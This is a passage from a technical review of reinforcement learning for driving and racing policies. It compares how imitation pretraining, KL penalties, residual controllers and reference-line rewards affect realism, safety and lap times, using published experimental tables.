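All the road users react to one another, and the reward encourages each one to stay close to its own recording. Successful training therefore brings the traffic around each car closer to what the original driver faced. This partly answers Canevaro and colleagues, who consider a distance reward undefined when road users react to one another, but their objection still applies when one car strays. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) argue that the most realistic behaviour for a car in a dangerous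 situation may be to avoid returning abruptly to its recorded path.

The results below use the 2023 version of the WOSAC realism score. The collision and off-road columns show two of its components, which measure agreement with the recordings rather than collision and off-road rates. Higher is better for all three scores.

| Model | Realism | Collision score | Off-road score | Mean displacement (m) |
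|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M parameters, imitation only | 0.490 | 0.544 | 0.525 | 6.3 |
| 1M, reinforcement learning from scratch | 0.320 | 0.239 | 0.164 | 7.8 |
| 1M, fine-tuned | 0.597 | 0.863 | 0.804 | 2.4 |
| 10M, imitation only | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 4.5 |
| 10M, fine-tuned | 0.608 | 0.877 | 0.825 | 2.4 |

With the same reward but no imitation pretraining, the model does little better than cars that hold a constant speed and heading, which score 0.287. Fine-tuning also helps more than making the model ten times larger, since the small fine-tuned model beats the large one that was only pretrained.

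Most of the improvement in collisions comes from the distance term. With the collision weight $\lambda$ set to 0, fine-tuning raises the small model's collision score from 0.544 to 0.834, apparently because the pretrained models crashed mainly when they drifted off course. A weight of 2 raises the score to 0.863 and barely affects displacement. At a weight of 10, the score falls back to 0.831 and mean displacement grows from 2.4 to 3.1 m. Peng and colleagues suggest that the rare and noisy collision signal then obscures the more informative distance signal.

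Fine-tuning also made some of the large model's motion less human. All four scores for speed, acceleration and turning fell, and turning speed fell the most, from 0.502 to 0.455. The simulations may also have become less varied. Before fine-tuning, the best of 32 simulations was on average 2.2 m closer to the recording than a typical one, but afterwards it was only 0.7 m closer. Part of that change comes from the removal of bad simulations, but a distance reward also discourages good alternatives to the recorded drive.

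Peng and colleagues then used the models as traffic for testing 64 planners and compared the resulting rankings with those from log replay. The correlation rose from 0.845 to 0.866 for the large model. This is weak evidence of better traffic, because a model trained to follow the recordings will tend to produce results similar to a replay of them.

### Why a human-like start fades

Pretraining gives the policy a prior, a set of tendencies that it has before it receives any reward. Unlike a penalty, this prior does not change which policy is best. It affects how quickly training moves away from human behaviour, as the narrow-gap example shows, where people squeeze through 2 per cent of the time. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of squeezing, and let training adjust only its log-odds, $\theta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The average change in one policy-gradient update is

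$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta Q$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Delta Q=0.1$ is the advantage of squeezing. With $\eta=1$, the policy needs about 570 updates to go from 2 to 50 per cent, and another 570 to reach 98 per cent. A policy that began at even odds would reach 98 per cent in half the time, but both end up squeezing almost always. If people squeezed only 0.2 per cent of the time, the first stage would take about 5,100 updates. A strong habit therefore lasts longer, because the policy rarely tries the alternative and so rarely receives a reward for it.

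Large rewards speed up the change. In the example of the child running into the road, braking starts at 1 per cent and is worth 2 points more than carrying on, and its probability reaches 50 per cent after about 54 updates. After 300 updates, the policy brakes more than 99 per cent of the time and, in the other situation, still squeezes less than 5 per cent of the time. Stopping early can therefore correct dangerous mistakes while keeping most of the human style, without any penalty. But the designer has to know when to stop, and the calculation treats the two situations separately. In a real network they share parameters, so a correction in one can change behaviour in the other.

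A KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy from its reference. With a policy-first penalty of weight 0.1, the policy in this example settles at about 5 per cent squeezing, however long training lasts. Continuing to train with an imitation loss has a similar effect in situations that the recordings cover. Without either, even a policy that starts out imitating humans can drift away from human habits, as happened in Diplomacy.

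### Traffic models held near their starting point

Ahmadi and colleagues, at Huawei and three Canadian institutions, fine-tune SMART with a KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the pretrained model. Their reward is the realism score itself. Since that score describes a set of simulations, they measure what each simulation contributes. With $S_{-i}$ as the score of the set without simulation $i$, the reward for simulation $i$ is

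$$r_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{-j}-S_{-i}$$

It is positive if leaving out that simulation hurts the score more than leaving out an average one. The researchers used four simulations per scene, a very small step size and one pass through the data, and aimed for a KL divergence of only 0.01. They also tried other rewards, with these results on the full Waymo validation set:

| Reward used for fine-tuning | Realism score | minADE (m) |
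|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained SMART) | 0.7804 | 1.302 |
| Realism score | 0.7830 | 1.315 |
| Distance | 0.7801 | 1.320 |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.7786 | 1.346 |
| Collisions, leaving the road and distance | 0.7803 | 1.331 |

The standard error of the realism scores is about 0.0003. Safety penalties alone made the traffic measurably less realistic, and adding a distance term to them restored the score. This supports keeping a human reference in the reward even with a KL penalty.

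Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that distance is a poor reward for realism, but their test is inconclusive. Training the model to reduce its distance from the recordings slightly increased that distance. Their starting model was also much better than Peng and colleagues', and may have had little drift left to correct. The realism reward uses the same formula as the evaluation, so its gain of 0.0026 shows that training can raise the score, but is weaker evidence that the traffic would look more human to an observer.

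Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, also use the realism score as a reward for SMART. Working with the ride-hailing company Didi, they put a second round of imitation after reinforcement learning to restore what the model might have forgotten. They varied the KL weight but did not remove the penalty:

| Training stage | KL weight | Realism score | minADE (m) |
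|---|---|---|---|
| After first imitation round | – | 0.7734 | 1.398 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.004 | 0.7732 | 1.439 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 0.7740 | 1.422 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.7724 | 1.422 |
| After second imitation round | 0.04 | 0.7746 | 1.419 |

The pattern fits the theory. A weak penalty lets the model drift, a strong one blocks improvement, and more imitation recovers some human-likeness. But the evidence is weak because these tests used only 2 per cent of the validation scenes. Scaled up for this smaller sample, the standard error that Ahmadi and colleagues report is about 0.002, larger than almost any difference in the table. Every version was tested on the same scenes, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but probably not enough to rank the three weights.

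On the full test set, the complete procedure scored 0.7858, against 0.7846 for the CAT-K version of SMART, which uses closed-loop imitation and no reward. The component for staying on the road rose from 0.9524 to 0.9554, and the collision component from 0.9702 to 0.9709. Reinforcement learning evidently improves little on a policy already trained by closed-loop imitation.

### Removing the imitation updates

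*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huazhong University and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, provides a more informative ablation, using a planner that works from camera images. The researchers selected 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic from 2,000 hours of expert driving. They rebuilt the clips with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a filmed scene as many small coloured blobs so that a computer can render it from new positions. They trained on 3,968 of these scenes and tested on the other 337.

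After imitation training, further training alternates PPO updates in the rebuilt scenes with imitation updates on the recordings. The reward penalises hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, and deviating too far from the expert's path or heading. Any of these ends the episode, partly because the rendered images become unreliable far from the original route.

Gao and colleagues varied how many reinforcement learning updates they made for each imitation update:

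| Reinforcement learning : imitation | Collisions (%) | Distance from expert's path | Forward jerk | Sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 22.9 | 0.238 | 3.93 | 0.103 |
| 2 : 1 | 13.7 | 0.274 | 4.54 | 0.092 |
| 4 : 1 | 8.9 | 0.257 | 4.50 | 0.082 |
| 8 : 1 | 12.5 | 0.323 | 5.29 | 0.115 |
| 1 : 0 | 14.3 | 0.345 | 4.20 | 0.085 |

Compared with the best mixture, removing the imitation updates raised collisions from 8.9 to 14.3 per cent and the distance from the expert's path by a third. Imitation therefore seems to improve safety as well as resemblance to the expert. The planner without these updates had also first been trained to imitate human driving, and its reward still penalised leaving the expert's path, so the comparison measures only the effect of continuing imitation.

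If the collision figures are shares of the 337 test scenes, they represent about 30 and 48 scenes. The gap is roughly twice its standard error, and the results do not change smoothly with the ratio. For example, the 8 : 1 mixture produces more jerk than the planner with no imitation updates. The experiment is good evidence that some reinforcement learning reduces collisions, moderate evidence that continuing imitation helps further, and poor evidence for any exact ratio.

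It also provides little evidence that imitation keeps driving smooth. Removing the imitation updates slightly reduced forward jerk and left sideways jerk almost unchanged. Imitation's effect on progress is unknown because none of the nine measures covers it. The distance measure uses the nearest point on the expert's path, so a car that drove very slowly along that path would still score well.

### Letting imitation propose and reinforcement learning choose

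The successor system, *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), limits what reinforcement learning can change. It trains a generator by imitation to propose several possible paths, then uses reinforcement learning to train a second network that scores those paths by their long-term results. The car follows the path with the highest score. The scoring network is called a discriminator, but unlike the one in GAIL, it does not measure whether driving looks human.

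Choosing among proposals keeps the car near human driving without a KL penalty, because the car can only follow a path that the generator has suggested. This also limits the car in emergencies. If the generator proposes a necessary swerve once in 100 attempts, a set of 32 proposals includes it only about 28 per cent of the time. More proposals make the swerve more likely to be included but require more computation. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the generator, but it changes only how fast the car moves along its path, so the learned steering stays largely the same.

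Gao and colleagues report that RAD-2 collides 56 per cent less often than strong planners of the same generative type trained by imitation. They trained it in a simulator that shifts recorded top-down maps of the scene to match the car's new position, which takes much less computation than rendering camera images.

RAD-2 also drove real vehicles in complex city traffic, an important step beyond the simulation results from Waymo and the first RAD system. The developers report smoother driving and better *perceived safety*, but these are their own claims, and perceived safety is an impression of the ride. Establishing a low collision rate on public roads would require far more driving.

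## Staying near a controller, a racing line or a racing driver

An optimiser or a professional driver can also supply a reference for driving at the limit of tyre grip. Racing is a good test of such references because lap time directly measures how much time a car loses by staying near them. Most of the experiments put one car alone on a track, so other drivers' reactions can't make the reference out of date. These experiments don't test courtesy or right of way, but they make it easier to separate the effects of copying a driver's actions from those of copying the driver's path.

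### From a racing line to a reward

A *racing line* is a planned path around a track with a planned speed at each point. One common optimiser looks for the path with the least curvature, then for the fastest speeds the car can hold along it. A controller turns this plan into commands. Pure pursuit steers along the arc that leads to a point on the path at a fixed look-ahead distance $d$:

$$\delta=\arctan\left(\frac{2Lx}{d^2}\right)$$

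Here $\delta$ is the steering angle, $L$ is the distance between the axles and $x$ is how far the point lies to one side. *RLPP* (Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses a model car with $L=0.325$ m and $d=1.2$ m, so a point 30 cm to one side calls for about 8 degrees of steering. The formula assumes that the tyres do not slip, which is false in fast corners. *Model predictive control* (MPC) instead uses a model of the car, often including its tyres, to compute the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, and recomputes the sequence as the car moves.

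A reward can compare the car with the line or with the controller's command. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023), in *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested one of each in a simulator for F1TENTH, a class of racing cars at a tenth of full size. Their *cross-track and heading* reward is

$$r=\frac{v}{v_{\max}}\cos\psi-d_c$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\psi$ is the angle between its heading and the direction of the track, and $d_c$ is its distance from the centre line. Their *trajectory-aided* reward is

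$$r=1-|v-v_c|-|\delta-\delta_c|$$

where $v_c$ and $\delta_c$ are the speed and steering angle that pure pursuit would choose from the car's current position. Since $v_c$ is the planned speed at the next point on the racing line, the first difference is also the error from the planned speed profile. Evans and colleagues multiply this reward by 0.2 and never let it fall below zero. Under both rewards, the policy also gains 1 point for finishing a lap and loses 1 for crashing.

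The cross-track term penalises the car for being off the line but does not indicate how to return. Pure pursuit gives a suitable command from wherever the car is, so it can serve as the expert in DAgger, and a computer can query it at every step. However, a policy rewarded for staying near the controller loses reward whenever it drives faster than the controller would, even if the faster lap is safe. The cross-track and heading reward is instead highest at full speed, and it contains no information about which corners require braking.

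A line penalty can also leave the policy some freedom. Ghignone and colleagues apply theirs only outside a tolerance band, and multiply it by the reward for progress and speed:

$$r=r_{\text{pos}}\,(1-p_{\text{dev}}-p_{\text{head}})-c$$

Here $r_{\text{pos}}$ is the reward for progress and speed, $p_{\text{dev}}$ and $p_{\text{head}}$ are the penalties for position and heading, and $c$ is 1 in a collision. An untrained policy that barely moves therefore loses almost no reward for being off the line, which makes exploration easier early in training.

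### Where the centre-line reward began to fail

Evans and colleagues trained policies that chose a speed and a steering angle ten times a second, using 20 laser distance measurements from each of two successive moments. The controller used in the reward needed a map, but the policies could drive without one after training. The researchers trained five policies per setting and raised the car's maximum speed from 4 to 8 m/s.

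On a copy of the Spanish Formula 1 track, policies trained with the centre-line reward finished every lap at a maximum speed of 4 m/s, half at 6 m/s and none at 8 m/s. Policies trained with the trajectory-aided reward finished 60 per cent at 6 m/s and 40 per cent at 8 m/s. The gap was wider in another experiment at 6 m/s, where the centre-line policies finished fewer than a quarter of their laps on three of four tracks and the trajectory-aided policies finished more than three quarters on all four. Completion rates on the Spanish track differ between the two experiments, so the size of the gap at 6 m/s is uncertain.

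The centre-line policies were slightly faster on the laps they finished. They stayed near top speed through the corners and let the car slide, so that it pointed more than 30 degrees away from its direction of travel. The simulator's tyre model is accurate only up to about 8 degrees, so this technique would probably not work on a real car. The trajectory-aided policies braked for corners and slid by up to 10 degrees.

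Both rewards use a reference line, so neither is pure reinforcement learning. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024) adds a pure reinforcement learning case, which rewards progress along the track and has the same bonus for finishing and penalty for crashing. During training, policies with this reward covered about 50 per cent of a lap on average before crashing, compared with about 70 per cent for the cross-track and heading reward and about 90 per cent for the trajectory-aided reward.

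These experiments show that a controller speeds up learning, but not that pure reinforcement learning cannot learn to race. In *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing*, each policy trained for 50,000 steps, or only 33 minutes of driving at 25 steps a second. Evans and colleagues allowed just under three hours. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues, 2026) used about 17 hours of simulated driving, with a reward for progress, small steering changes and no collisions. Its plain reinforcement learning policy crashed only 0.07 times per lap on tracks it had never driven.

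The trajectory-aided policies were also much slower than their reference. In *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing*, a controller following the racing line lapped four tracks in 16.8 to 35.9 seconds, and the learned policy took 19 to 29 per cent longer. The controller had an advantage because the simulator gave it the car's exact position, while the policy had only laser measurements. Even so, the policy had not yet reached the limit that the reward places on its performance.

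An older comparison suggests that a line reward can make driving faster but less safe. In *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (2021), the cross-track and heading reward gave the fastest average laps, but policies trained without any racing reward crashed least.

### Correcting the controller's commands

In *residual learning*, the controller takes part in the driving. It proposes a command, and the policy adds a correction:

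$$a=a_{\text{controller}}+\omega\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

The factor $\omega$ limits how much a residual policy can correct the controller's action. If the controller steers 10 degrees to the left and the largest correction is 5 degrees, the car cannot steer right, even if that would increase the reward. A deviation penalty only lowers the reward for actions that differ from the controller's, so the policy can still take them.

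Ghignone and colleagues trained a correction to pure pursuit in simulation, then ran it on a physical F1TENTH car without further training. On the real track they multiplied the correction by 0.55, the largest factor that let the car complete ten laps in a row while still improving on pure pursuit. The average lap time fell from 14.35 to 13.60 seconds. MPC and another controller that accounts for tyre slip were still about 7 per cent faster, so engineers with a good tyre model would have done better using one of those instead of the learned correction.

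They also tested a learned policy that received the racing line as an input but had no underlying controller. It could not finish ten laps, even with its speed commands scaled down by a similar factor. This is good evidence that a controller can help a policy transfer from simulation to a real car, though it comes from one track and a comparison with one other policy.

Trumpp and colleagues argue that the controller is useful mainly at the start. They fade it out during the first quarter of training:

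$$\mu=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{controller}}+a_{\text{policy}}$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the policy's distribution over actions and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Their usual controller steers according to the car's distance from the racing line and its heading error. They compared this method with several others on 15 training tracks and six new ones, training each from five random seeds. A race lasts five laps, and each crash adds five seconds.

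| Method | Race time, training tracks (s) | Race time, new tracks (s) | Crashes per lap, new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 53.9 | 53.7 | 0.00 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 49.9 | 51.8 | 0.07 |
| Cloning the controller first | 48.3 | 50.4 | 0.06 |
| Permanent controller plus correction | 49.8 | 58.0 | 0.22 |
| Controller faded out | 46.2 | 47.1 | 0.00 |

The permanent controller's poor result on new tracks comes almost entirely from one track, where the car crashed 1.24 times per lap. Without that track, its average race time is 52.3 seconds, about the same as plain reinforcement learning at 52.5. This suggests that keeping the controller permanently brought no lasting gain in speed, but it did lead to far fewer crashes during training than plain reinforcement learning.

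The reward has no term for staying near the controller's line, so the faded policy's advantage must come from better learning. In a separate test, a slower fade gave results closer to those of the permanent controller.

The advantage also held for a physical car on a track not used in training. The faded policy finished five laps in 30.5 seconds, against 34.4 for plain reinforcement learning and 40.2 for a simple controller that steers towards the largest gap ahead. Both learned results come from the best of five training runs, and Trumpp and colleagues did not test the permanent controller on the car. Plain reinforcement learning also transferred to the car, so a reference is not essential for driving a real car at this scale. Removing the controller also removes any safety guarantee it could provide.

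Other recent work tries to avoid using a racing line. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) fits the simulator's parameters to an F1TENTH car and varies them during training. The policy's goal is to progress along the centre line within the track limits. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) objects that policies trained to track a trajectory need a map and a precomputed line for each track. This objection applies to policies that take the line as an input and to residual policies whose controller follows one, but not to the faded or trajectory-aided policies after training.

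### A professional's actions and a professional's path

Race engineers sometimes need a policy that resembles a particular driver, because the best set-up of a car depends on who will drive it. Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) at the Toyota Research Institute worked on this problem in *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, using a detailed simulation of a Lexus GT3 racing car at Fuji Speedway. The simulated car had four set-ups, which differed in tyre grip, and a professional drove all four in a simulator with a moving base.

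Their task reward gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts penalties for leaving the track, excessive tyre slip and abrupt control inputs. They then added human data in three ways. Sharing demonstrations puts recorded human driving into the pool of experience from which the policy learns. An imitation loss adds behavioural cloning to the reinforcement learning, as in BC-SAC. A path penalty becomes part of the reward:

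$$R_{\text{path}}=-0.1\,\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\max(\sigma,\sigma_{\min})^2}$$

Here $y$ is the car's sideways position, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the driver's position at the same point on the track. The penalty is strictest where the driver is most consistent, but the floor $\sigma_{\min}=1$ keeps it from becoming extreme. At 50 m/s, the car earns 5 points per step for progress. If lengths are in metres, a car one metre off the driver's average line loses at most 0.1 points per step, and a car five metres off loses up to 2.5.

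In the table, a higher action likelihood means the policy is more likely to do what the human did. Path deviation is the size of the unweighted penalty. Lap times are averages over the four set-ups, and each row covers four training runs.

| Training | Action likelihood (log) | Path deviation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −5.88 | 85,804 | 96.69 |
| Imitation loss | 4.62 | 86,405 | 96.75 |
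| Imitation loss and shared demonstrations | 4.95 | 89,732 | 96.72 |
| Path penalty | −1.09 | 508 | 96.42 |
| Path penalty and imitation loss | 4.91 | 2,842 | 96.54 |

The imitation loss changed the policy's actions in the human's situations but did not change its path. The loss applies only to situations on the human's line, which a policy following a different line seldom encounters. The path penalty reduced path deviation by a factor of about 170 and had a modest effect on actions. Path deviation is measured in squared distance, so the typical distance from the human's line fell by a factor of about 13. Sharing demonstrations had little effect on either actions or path deviation.

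A policy trained with both the path penalty and the imitation loss resembled the driver in both respects, but it kept to the path less closely than one trained with the path penalty alone. The two signals conflict slightly, as one would expect if copying the driver's pedal inputs is not always the best way to follow the driver's line quickly.

The path penalty also made the policy 0.27 seconds faster on average, and faster with every set-up. The spread between training runs was well under 0.1 seconds, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. A penalty cannot improve the best lap possible under the original reward, so the policy trained on that reward alone must have settled on a line that was good but not the best. That policy braked late, kept close to the inside of corners and lost some time on the way out. Training with the penalty for leaving the human's line led to a better one.

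The policy with the path penalty lapped almost two seconds faster than the professional, whose best laps averaged 98.35 seconds. Subosits and colleagues left speed out of the penalty, so the policy could follow the human's line at a higher speed.

### Setting a minimum level of imitation

Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, also want a policy that can stand in for a professional driver when engineers test set-ups. Several of them work at Porsche. Instead of choosing a penalty weight, the designer chooses how close the policy must stay to the reference. Closeness is

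$$r^s=e^{-k d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the reference line and $k$ is a constant. Training maximises progress subject to the condition that the average of $r^s$ is at least a target $\hat R$. After each policy update, the system adjusts the weight $w$ on closeness:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\big(\hat R-\text{average } r^s\big)$$

with $\eta$ as a small step size. The weight rises when the policy strays too far and falls when it is closer than necessary. Ju and colleagues chose a target that corresponds to an average offset of about 0.325 m.

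A mistake in racing can take several seconds to show, as when a car enters a corner slightly too fast and runs wide at the exit. The network therefore also predicts the car's path over a horizon, listed as 100 steps in the published settings. It predicts a few control points of a smooth Bézier curve, each with an uncertainty, rather than 100 separate positions. The reward includes the car's expected progress over this horizon and its expected closeness to the reference. Closeness counts 20 per cent less with each step ahead, so a point ten steps away has about a tenth of the full weight.

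The human data come from professionals in a driving simulator. To test how well the method generalises, Ju and colleagues trained on 42 laps and held out 14. They fit a probability distribution to the recorded lines and draw new lines from it. The policy receives the next five seconds of the chosen line as input, unlike the policy of Emuna and colleagues, which had to match randomly drawn curves without observing them. Training starts with behavioural cloning and continues with PPO.

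The table compares the method with three others. Each cell gives the lap time and the average distance from the reference line. The first track has 20 training runs per method, and the other tracks have five.

| Method | Track A | Track B | Track C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation constraint with look-ahead | 66.23 s, 0.29 m | 66.89 s, 0.24 m | 69.69 s, 0.30 m |
| Fixed weight, no look-ahead | 66.96 s, 0.45 m | 67.06 s, 0.27 m | 69.32 s, 0.73 m |
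| Discriminator reward | 66.78 s, 0.13 m | 67.40 s, 0.08 m | 69.82 s, 0.15 m |
| No imitation reward | 67.21 s, 0.77 m | 67.46 s, 0.71 m | 69.91 s, 0.97 m |

The constrained policy is fastest on two tracks and keeps a similar distance from the line on all three. On track C, the fixed-weight policy is 0.37 seconds faster but more than twice as far from the line. Ju and colleagues tuned its weight on track A, and that weight appears to have been too weak to keep the policy near the line on track C.

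The lead on track A is probably smaller than the table indicates. In a wider search over weights, the fixed-weight method reached 66.44 seconds, and the discriminator reward reached 66.48 seconds at an offset of 0.16 m. Compared with these times, the lead is 0.2 to 0.25 seconds rather than 0.5 to 0.7. That still matters in professional racing, where the gap between first and second in qualifying is usually under 0.2 seconds, according to Ju and colleagues. But the discriminator-trained policy stays closer to the driver.

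The automatic weight itself adds little speed. A fixed weight of 0.5 gave 66.12 seconds at 0.38 m, a fixed weight of 1.6 gave 66.23 seconds at 0.27 m, and the automatic weight gave 66.16 seconds at 0.26 m. Its main benefit is that the designer does not have to search for a suitable value on every track.

Another experiment supports the Toyota finding that a human line can help a policy go faster. Adding the closeness reward cut the lap time from 66.71 to 66.53 seconds without the path predictor, and from 66.45 to 66.32 seconds with it. The policies without the closeness reward are not pure reinforcement learning either, because their progress reward also uses the reference line. In one lap that Ju and colleagues examine, the policy follows the human's line but gains time by continuing to accelerate at two points where the human lifts off the throttle before braking.

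To check the policies against a driver's judgement, the researchers took three set-ups from a session in which a professional driver had described how each one handled. They trained one policy per set-up, ran every policy on all three cars and kept the best 100 of the 150 laps for each car. One set-up produced the fastest single laps but varied more from lap to lap. Another was slightly slower but more consistent, which was the kind of car the professional preferred. This agreement is encouraging, but a random choice among three set-ups would match the driver's favourite a third of the time.

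### Gran Turismo Sophy and the human ceiling

The best-known racing policies did not need a human racing line. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a reward for progress along the course in a realistic racing game. It beat the game's built-in driver and the fastest of more than 50,000 human players. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained Gran Turismo Sophy, which beat champions in time trials and in races with other cars.

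GT Sophy's racing lines differ from a champion's mainly in precision. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) compares GT Sophy and a newer policy that drives from images with Mikail Hizal, a champion at the game's world series in 2019 and 2020. Both policies follow nearly perfect lines, while Hizal's are skilled but less exact. A penalty strong enough to make a policy copy a champion's small errors would therefore slow it down.

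This does not show that every reference limits performance. Nobody in these comparisons retrained GT Sophy with a human reference, so its victories show only that a policy can beat champions without one. The built-in driver is a poor substitute for that experiment because, according to *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), the one in Gran Turismo 7 tracks a human expert's path by fixed rules and so cannot learn to improve on it. The Toyota policy beat its human driver by almost two seconds while following his line, which is stronger evidence that a loose penalty on position allows superhuman speed.

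GT Sophy also trains and races in the same simulated physics, so a technique that works only in the simulator can still win. The same technique could crash a physical car, and staying near a reference can help a policy avoid it.

Specialising in one simulated car also makes a policy less useful to engineers. Subosits and colleagues note that the policy of Fuchs and colleagues could lap slightly slower when the car's tyres had more grip, which would mislead anyone using it to compare set-ups. They trained their own policy on all four set-ups, and it ranked them in the order engineers would expect. This more varied training fixed the fault without human data or any other reference.

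## Choosing the penalty weight, and references that mislead

Road driving has no single measure of performance like lap time in racing, so designers must balance how often the car completes its drive against how human its driving looks. A single penalty weight pulls the policy toward the reference equally strongly whether the reference is right or wrong, so designers must choose the weight based on how the reference can mislead.

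### Fixed weights

The simplest way to choose the weight is to train with several fixed values and keep the best one. Cornelisse and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence from their human anchor grew steadily throughout training. Adding a penalty kept the policy close to the anchor, and it still reached its goals about as often. A moderate weight may therefore reduce task performance very little when the task leaves driving style open.

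*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, which introduces the NOMAD method, compares weights by plotting goal completion against realism for policies saved during training. Heavier weights made driving more realistic but reduced goal completion. A weight of 0.08 gave the best balance. At that weight, choosing a policy with a goal completion rate 7 percentage points higher lowered the realism score by only 0.012.

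In racing, Ju and colleagues published figures for each weight they tried. These are the results for the discriminator reward, which scores how human the driving looks:

| Weight on discriminator reward | Lap time (s) | Distance from human line (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 66.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 66.80 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 67.63 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 68.59 | 0.14 |

Raising the penalty weight up to 0.05 brings the car much closer to the human line and barely slows it. Above 0.1, the car loses nearly two seconds and gets no closer. For the reward based on distance from the line, raising the weight from 0.2 to 1 cut the average distance from 0.71 to 0.42 m without slowing the car. The useful range therefore depends on the form of the reward, and a weight copied from another system may fall well outside it.

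### Weights that change during training

A designer can start with a heavy weight and reduce it as the policy improves. If the weight falls to zero, the final objective contains only the task reward, and the best policy in the narrow-gap example would always squeeze through. Reducing the weight to zero suits a reference that only has to speed up learning, like the controller that Trumpp and colleagues faded out. If the finished policy has to drive like a person, the weight must stay above zero.

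Another approach is to choose a target divergence $D_{\text{target}}$ and let training find the weight. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* gives a simple rule for this. After each update, it measures the average divergence $\bar D$ and sets

$$\beta\leftarrow\begin{cases}2\beta & \text{if }\bar D>1.5\,D_{\text{target}}\\ \beta/2 & \text{if }\bar D<D_{\text{target}}/1.5\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

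That paper measures divergence from the previous version of the policy to keep each update small, but the same rule can keep a policy close to a frozen model of human driving.

The target can also be a formal constraint. Training then maximises the return subject to $\bar D\le\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest average divergence allowed. The standard solution subtracts $\lambda(\bar D-\epsilon)$ from the return and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ along with the policy:

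$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\bar D-\epsilon)\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Ju and colleagues adjust their weight on closeness to the human line in much the same way. Once $\lambda$ settles, training solves the same problem as it would with a fixed penalty of that weight. The constraint therefore changes how the designer chooses the trade-off, but doesn't make better trade-offs available.

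The main advantage of a constraint on the divergence is that it adapts to the scale of the reward. In the narrow-gap example, a policy-first penalty of weight 0.1 gives a policy that squeezes through 5 per cent of the time, with a divergence of 0.019. If the designer doubled every reward, the same weight would let squeezing rise to 13 per cent. A constraint with $\epsilon=0.019$ would instead raise the weight $\lambda$ to 0.2 and keep squeezing at 5 per cent.

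Because the limit applies to the average divergence, the policy can depart far from the reference in rare situations. In the emergency-braking example, a limit of 0.019 in every situation would let the car brake only about 3.5 per cent of the time, however large the reward for braking. Braking 99 per cent of the time means a divergence of 4.5 at that moment, but if only one moment in a thousand is like this, it adds only 0.0045 to the average.

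### A fixed penalty and a constraint in city traffic

Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, compared a fixed penalty weight with a constraint in simulated city traffic. One person demonstrated a left turn across a busy road and a drive through a roundabout, using a keyboard to change speed and lane. The driver demonstrated the left turn 40 times aggressively, edging forward to make others yield, and 40 times cautiously, and demonstrated the roundabout 40 times.

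The researchers cloned this driving and used the cloned policy as the reference for a policy trained with a sparse reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. The fixed penalty weight was 0.002, and the constraint allowed a divergence of 0.8. If the policy and the reference have equally wide bell curves over actions, a divergence of 0.8 puts their centres about 1.3 standard deviations apart.

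The table gives the percentage of 50 test drives that succeeded. SAC is the pure reinforcement learning baseline. It was given a small extra reward for speed because it learned poorly from the sparse reward.

| Method | Left turn, aggressive | Left turn, cautious | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned reference alone | 72 | 70 | 36 |
| SAC | 78 | 78 | 74 |
| Constraint | 92 | 90 | 80 |
| Fixed penalty | 96 | 96 | 84 |

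Both ways of using the reference beat pure reinforcement learning on the left turn, but the roundabout results are closer. The fixed penalty's lead over the constraint is only two or three drives out of 50, too few to settle which is better. The comparison is also confounded, because the fixed penalty is part of the reward, while the constraint applies only to the policy update. Huang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps in the roundabout because it supplies feedback during a long drive with a sparse reward.

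A constraint also needs a target the designer can interpret. Ju and colleagues require a minimum average of $e^{-kd^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the human line. They give the target as 0.009 in some places and 0.9 in another, and list $k$ as 0.01. If $d$ is in metres, their stated offset of 0.325 m would give 0.999, which matches neither figure. A target in metres would be easier to check and reproduce.

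### Poor judgement and errors in human data

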